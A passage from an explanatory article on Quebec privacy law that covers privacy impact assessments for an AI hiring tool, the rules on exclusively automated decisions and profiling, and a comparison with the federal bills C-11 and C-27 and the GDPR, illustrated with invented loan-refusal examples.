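| The chain has no right to train the tool on old applications | Moderate (2) | Low (1) | Low (1) | Use only the files of people who consent | Probability Low (1), impact Low (1), overall Low (1) |
| Someone steals the applications from the supplier | Low (1) | Moderate (2) | Low (1) | Replace names and emails with random codes; delete files after use | Probability Low (1), impact Low (1), overall Low (1) |
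| The tool ranks members of minorities lower | High (3) | High (3) | High (3) | Remove postal codes; replace managers' choices with the job's stated requirements; test results by group; have recruiters read a sample of low-ranked applications | Probability Moderate (2), impact High (3), overall Moderate (2) |

The assessor has rounded down wherever probability and impact differ. Rounding up would make the residual risk of discrimination High (3), and the model provides no basis for choosing between the two. The individual scores are also matters of judgement. Nobody can know before testing the corrected tool whether it is "possible" or "very likely" that it is still biased. Sensitivity depends on context too. A subscriber's name is not sensitive at a general news magazine, but Canada's Privacy Commissioner found that it was at Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs.

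In the first row, using the old applications scores Low because it would do most past candidates little harm, even though it may be illegal. The assessor has to identify this legal problem in Part C, which covers unmet legal obligations as well as risks. The remedy could also make the tool more biased, because the people who consent may not be typical of all candidates. The model requires the assessor to record risks that the safeguards create.

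In Part C, the assessor would probably recommend a limited trial, provided that the chain shows why a simple checklist would not be enough. A real employer should also read the CAI's spring 2025 guidance on recruitment, which BLG translated in *Recruitment Of Personnel And Protection Of Privacy* (2025).

### The model and the regulator's guide today

Gautrais and Aubin said they wrote the model partly because the guide from the Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI) did not yet take Bill 64 into account. The CAI fixed this with *Réaliser une évaluation des facteurs relatifs à la vie privée* (2023), released on 22 September 2023, the day the duty to assess new systems took effect. The current version dates from April 2024 and comes with a report template. It covers both public bodies and businesses, so it is now the better place to start for an ordinary project.

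The CAI's guide suggests scoring severity and probability from 1 to 4 and multiplying them. A result of 6 to 8 is high, 9 to 12 is very high and 16 is unacceptable. On this scale, the grocery chain's risk of discrimination could start at 16 and fall to 8 or 12 after the corrections, which is still high or very high. The formula doesn't determine how to choose the scores, and the CAI admits that the process is subjective. In BLG's translation, "major consequences for an individual" appears under both level 3 and level 4. The guide handles illegality better than the model, because an organization must eliminate any risk that involves breaking the law, whatever its score.

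The guide lists discrimination as a possible consequence of a privacy risk but does not examine its causes. Its advice on AI is mostly to understand a new technology before using it and to consult a specialist if necessary. The 2022 model is still more useful for AI projects. *Quand effectuer une évaluation des facteurs relatifs à la vie privée (EFVP)* (2026), a decision chart from the Quebec government secretariat responsible for democratic reform, access to information and secularism, has since moved slightly closer to the model by including a question about whether a project involves a decision-making process that will affect the person concerned.

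Neither document covers generative AI in much detail. The model predates ChatGPT, and the guide refers readers to a position paper by the CAI and its Canadian counterparts. The CAI does not appear to have published a separate guide on generative AI in 2025 or 2026. When it released the ChatGPT investigation, its president, Lise Girard, said that innovation alone could not justify infringing fundamental rights (Commission d'accès à l'information, 2026). The Oakes questions in the model lead to the same conclusion, since novelty is not a legitimate objective.

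It is unclear whether any organization has used the model. Gautrais and Aubin do not name any that tested it, and a business that used it would have no general duty to publish the result or send it to the CAI.

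## Automated decisions and profiling in Quebec law and the federal bills

A person who is refused a job or a loan will probably never see the company's privacy impact assessment. Law 25 gives that person more direct rights if a computer made the decision alone. Section 12.1 of the Private Sector Act sets the rule for businesses, and section 65.2 of the Access Act sets it for public bodies. Section 8.1 of the Private Sector Act separately covers technology that identifies, locates or profiles people, whether or not a decision follows.

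### What people can find out

Section 12.1 covers a decision "based exclusively on an automated processing" of personal information, in the wording of Légis Québec's *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (1993). The business must tell the person that it made the decision this way, at the latest when it announces the result. If the person asks, it must also tell them:

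- which personal information it used;
- the reasons for the decision, and the principal factors and parameters that led to it; and
- that they have a right to have the information corrected.

The person must also have a chance to submit observations to an employee who is in a position to review the decision.

The bill as tabled required notice at or before the decision. Under the final text, a rejected applicant can learn about the software in the same email as the rejection. The notice doesn't have to mention the right to an explanation, so that right mostly helps people who already know about it.

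Section 11 applies to every decision about a person, automated or not. A business must ensure that the information it uses for the decision is accurate and up to date, and must keep it for at least a year afterwards. Otherwise, the business could delete the evidence before anyone asked for it.

Section 65.2 imposes similar duties on public bodies. As tabled, it gave citizens no chance to submit observations. The regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, objected in its brief to the committee, *Projet de loi no 64, Loi modernisant des dispositions législatives* (2020). The Commission considered it unreasonable to make people apply for a formal administrative review before they could speak to an employee about a possible error. Legislators later added the right to submit observations.

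The Gouvernement du Québec's *Décision fondée exclusivement sur un traitement automatisé de renseignements personnels*, a guide for public bodies, lists four conditions that must all be met for section 65.2 to apply. The organization makes a decision about a natural person, the decision will affect that person (for instance by refusing a grant, a school admission or access to health services), it relies on personal information, and it relies *exclusively* on automated processing, so that no human intervention has a real effect on it. The public body must then tell the person, without waiting for a request, about the right to submit observations, and give the contact details of the employee who will receive them.

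### How Gautrais and Aubin read these duties

BLG's summary of the 2020 hearings includes no comment from Gautrais on automated decisions. He published his interpretation of the rules in the 2022 assessment model, which Nicolas Aubin also signed, so the views that follow belong to both of them.

Law 25 does not define a "decision". Gautrais and Aubin think the result must be capable of harming the person, or at least have an effect that could justify human review. Software that sharpens images would not qualify, however sensitive the images. They reason that the right to submit observations would make no sense if there were nothing to review. This limit is sensible, and the government's second question leads to a similar one.

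They rely on a Quebec government post explaining the Access Act for the meaning of "exclusively". According to the post, a decision is exclusively automated if no natural person exercised significant control over it, so an organization can't escape its duties by adding a minor human step that could not change the result. But the post treats a decision-support tool as outside the rule, because the tool doesn't make the decision.

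Gautrais and Aubin point out that the rule does not depend on whether a system uses artificial intelligence. Many AI systems make no decisions of this kind, but even a simple spreadsheet that automatically rejects every applicant who earns less than $30,000 would.

Under the model's explainability principle, the company must explain the logic of the decision, perhaps with a diagram or a table, well enough for people to choose whether to seek a review. It does not have to describe its software with scientific precision, which might only confuse them. A company that buys its software must still provide the explanation, so Gautrais and Aubin suggest getting a usable one from the supplier.

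Their checklist goes further than section 12.1 in some respects. The assessor checks whether the company describes the technology's limits, justifies each category of information and explains why any profile is relevant. But much of the checklist concerns how the system works in general, whereas the Act requires the reasons and factors that led to *the decision*. For example, "We consider income, debts and payment history" describes a system without explaining what counted against a particular applicant.

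The chapter on accuracy distinguishes wrong information from wrong conclusions. People can have inaccurate, incomplete or ambiguous information corrected. But according to Gautrais and Aubin, a person cannot demand the correction of a prediction that doesn't claim to be a fact if the company collected and used the information legally. To catch bad predictions, the company should be able to trace the information behind each decision and keep a register of decisions that turned out to be wrong.

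Gautrais and Aubin are most demanding about human review, which they want to involve real judgement rather than be a formality. The reviewer needs the skill and authority to overturn the decision, must answer for the outcome and should be reasonably sceptical of the software. The company should also be able to explain why the reviewer confirmed or reversed a decision.

The Act itself requires only a chance to submit observations to someone able to review the decision. It does not expressly require that person to reconsider the decision or reply with reasons. Gautrais and Aubin's reading is better, because a chance to speak to someone who may ignore you is of little use. But a company could still argue that it met the wording of section 12.1 by hearing the observations and doing nothing more.

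### An invented example: two loan refusals

A hypothetical Quebec finance company (not a bank, since PIPEDA covers banks) offers car loans. Its software scores each applicant and requires at least 620. One applicant scores 590, partly because her file includes an unpaid $3,100 debt that belongs to someone with the same name. The debt lowers her score by 45 points, so without it she would score 635 and get the loan.

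In the first version, the software rejects her and sends an email, with no employee involved. Section 12.1 clearly applies, so the company must tell her in the email that the decision was exclusively automated. When she asks for an explanation, the company has to disclose the debt and its role in the refusal, and probably also the minimum score, which is a parameter of the decision.

She can then ask in writing for a correction, and the company must answer within 30 days. If it agrees, it must notify whoever supplied the information and anyone who received it in the previous six months. Gautrais and Aubin read the law as letting her have the debt corrected but not the score, because the score is only a prediction. She therefore also needs the employee who can review the decision, run the software again and approve the loan.

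In the second version, the software recommends refusal and an employee clicks "approve recommendation" after six seconds. The employee sees the score but not the file, handles 400 applications this way in 40 minutes, and has not disagreed with the software all year. The company considers this a human decision and sends an ordinary rejection letter.

Under the government's test, the company is probably wrong, because the click had no real effect on the result and nobody exercised significant control. The applicant should have all the rights she had in the first version. But she doesn't know about the six seconds, and the company did not send the notice that might have made her suspicious.

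She could complain to the regulator, which can demand any document it needs to check compliance. The case would then depend on the company's records of details such as how long employees spend on each file and how often they overrule the software. Section 12.1 does not require a company to keep such records. This is a good argument for the documentation Gautrais favours, but a company with something to hide has little reason to provide it voluntarily.

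Now suppose that the employee spends ten minutes on each file and rejects one recommendation in 20, but misses the mistaken debt. The applicant is still refused the loan because of the same error. The software is now a decision-support tool, so section 12.1 does not apply. She can still ask to see and correct her information, but she has no right under that section to learn that software scored her, why it scored her badly or whom she can ask to review the decision.

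### Objections to "exclusively"

Three public bodies criticized the word "exclusively" in 2020. The Office de la protection du consommateur, Quebec's consumer protection office, asked why the duty to notify was limited to exclusively automated decisions. According to BLG's summary, it wanted businesses to tell consumers about every decision made using their information.

That would probably be too much. The office itself told the committee that consumers faced a deluge of information, and a notice for every minor decision would add to it. People would soon ignore these notices the way they ignore privacy policies.

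The Commission d'accès à l'information worried that organizations could avoid the rules by giving a human a minimal part in an otherwise automated process. It recommended deleting "exclusively" from both acts. The government's "real effect" test partly addresses this concern, because token approvals do not count under it. But the test comes from administrative guidance, not the acts, so a court could read "exclusively" more literally.

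Berwald, Carpentier and Forcier (2020), writing for Quebec's human rights commission, made the same recommendation in *Mémoire à la Commission des institutions de l'Assemblée nationale*. They noted that public bodies also use software to help employees make decisions, that this also affects people's rights, and that the bill made no provision for those people. They also wanted a right to human intervention and to contest the result.

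They were too harsh in writing that the bill offered only information and correction, because the version of section 12.1 they quoted already let people submit observations to a business. Their claim was correct for public bodies, and they were right that submitting observations is weaker than contesting a decision.

Drawing on research into the similar European right, Berwald and colleagues warned that a right to an explanation leaves the person affected with the burden of challenging the decision, and that processing on this scale may be practically impossible to explain. The loan applicant can spot a debt that isn't hers, but she would have much more trouble spotting that the software gives lower scores to everyone in her neighbourhood, because her explanation would contain no information about other applicants. To find that kind of error, the company or the regulator has to test many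 decisions.

In 2020, the CAI wanted organizations to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment covering all fundamental rights before using automated decision systems. The Gouvernement du Québec now recommends such an assessment to public bodies, particularly to avoid bias, but does not list it among their legal obligations.

The GDPR also uses the word "exclusively", but it is stricter than Quebec's law, which doesn't prohibit any category of automated decision outright. Gautrais and Aubin explain that the GDPR in principle prohibits exclusively automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, unless they are necessary for a contract, legislation authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person generally has the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

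### Profiling

Profiling means collecting and using personal information to assess a person's characteristics, such as their work performance, economic situation, health, interests or behaviour. It doesn't have to lead to a decision. A shop that works out which customers are probably pregnant has profiled them even if it never acts on the result.

Under section 8.1, a business that collects information from people using technology that can identify, locate or profile them must first tell them about the technology and how to activate those functions. Section 65.0.1 of the Access Act sets a parallel rule for public bodies.

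The bill originally said "deactivate" rather than "activate". It required organizations to explain how to turn the functions off, but only if they offered a way to do so. The Commission d'accès à l'information wanted them to offer one in almost every case, and Berwald and colleagues complained that people would have no right to object. Legislators then changed the word to "activate". If people need to know how to turn profiling on, it should presumably be off by default, although section 8.1 does not say so directly.

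Gautrais and Aubin use the new verb in their chapter on transparency, but their chapter on explainability still refers to deactivating profiling. Anyone using the model should follow the Act on this point.

Turning a function on is a form of consent, and it has the weaknesses Gautrais sees in consent generally. Suppose the finance company's app asks loan applicants to switch on their phone's location so it can infer whether they go to work regularly. Someone who badly needs a car will probably agree without much thought.

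Two other rules protect this applicant better because they don't depend on her choice. The company may collect only the information it needs for its stated purpose. It also may not refuse her a loan for withholding information unless the information is necessary for the contract, the law authorizes its collection, or there are reasonable grounds to believe that her request is unlawful. In case of doubt, the Act treats the information as unnecessary. The company would struggle to show that it needs to track applicants' movements when it could ask for a pay slip.

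Section 8.1 also has gaps. It applies when a business uses such technology to collect information *from the person*, so it does not clearly cover a profile built entirely from purchased data. In 2020, the Commission d'accès à l'information warned that words like "collect" fit badly with information an algorithm infers. It asked legislators to make clear that privacy duties cover inferred information, and to ban profiling with sensitive information unless the person expressly consents or the law expressly allows it. Section 8.1 contains no such ban, though a business generally needs express consent to use sensitive information for a new purpose.

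Enforcement of section 8.1 is also less explicit. The list of failures that can lead to an administrative penalty, as published on Légis Québec, has a specific entry for breaches of section 12.1 but none for section 8.1. The regulator would probably have to rely on the general entry for collecting or using information illegally.

### The federal alternative

Bills C-11 and C-27, the two failed attempts to replace PIPEDA, would have covered both versions of the loan refusal. They applied to any technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement, so it didn't matter whether an employee clicked a button or studied the file. They covered predictions and recommendations as well as decisions.

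| | Quebec | C-11 | C-27 | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A decision based exclusively on automated processing | A prediction, recommendation or decision by a system that assists or replaces human judgement | The same as C-11, if it could have a significant impact on the person | An exclusively automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects |
| Notice | To each person, by the time they learn the result | A general public account of systems that could have significant impacts | The same as C-11 | To each person |
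| Explanation | The information used, and the reasons, principal factors and parameters | The result, and how the company obtained the information | The type and source of information, and the reasons or principal factors | Useful information about the logic involved, and the expected consequences |
| Human review | A chance to submit observations to someone able to review the decision | No specific right | No specific right | Human intervention and a right to contest the decision |

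The federal bills would have given more people a right to an explanation, but Quebec's law gives people more recourse after they receive one. Under C-27, the applicant in the second version could have discovered the mistaken debt without proving anything about the employee's six seconds, but the bill would not have guaranteed her a person to discuss it with. She could have asked the company to correct the debt and then applied again in the hope of a better score.

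C-27's significant-impact threshold is a better way to limit the rule than the word "exclusively". Companies would not have to explain trivial uses of software, and a person could tell whether the rule applied from what happened to her, without knowing the company's internal procedures. Combined with Quebec's individual notice and access to a reviewer, the threshold would meet most of the objections from 2020 without requiring a notice for every decision.

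C-27's proposed artificial intelligence act would have required those responsible for "high-impact" systems to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased results before the systems harmed anyone. This might have caught software that gave lower scores to a whole neighbourhood, but the act would have given a rejected applicant no individual right to an explanation or a review.

For now, the applicant's rights depend partly on the lender. She can use section 12.1 if a Quebec finance company's software rejects her, but if a bank's software does, PIPEDA applies instead. It lets her see and correct her information but has no specific rule on automated decisions.
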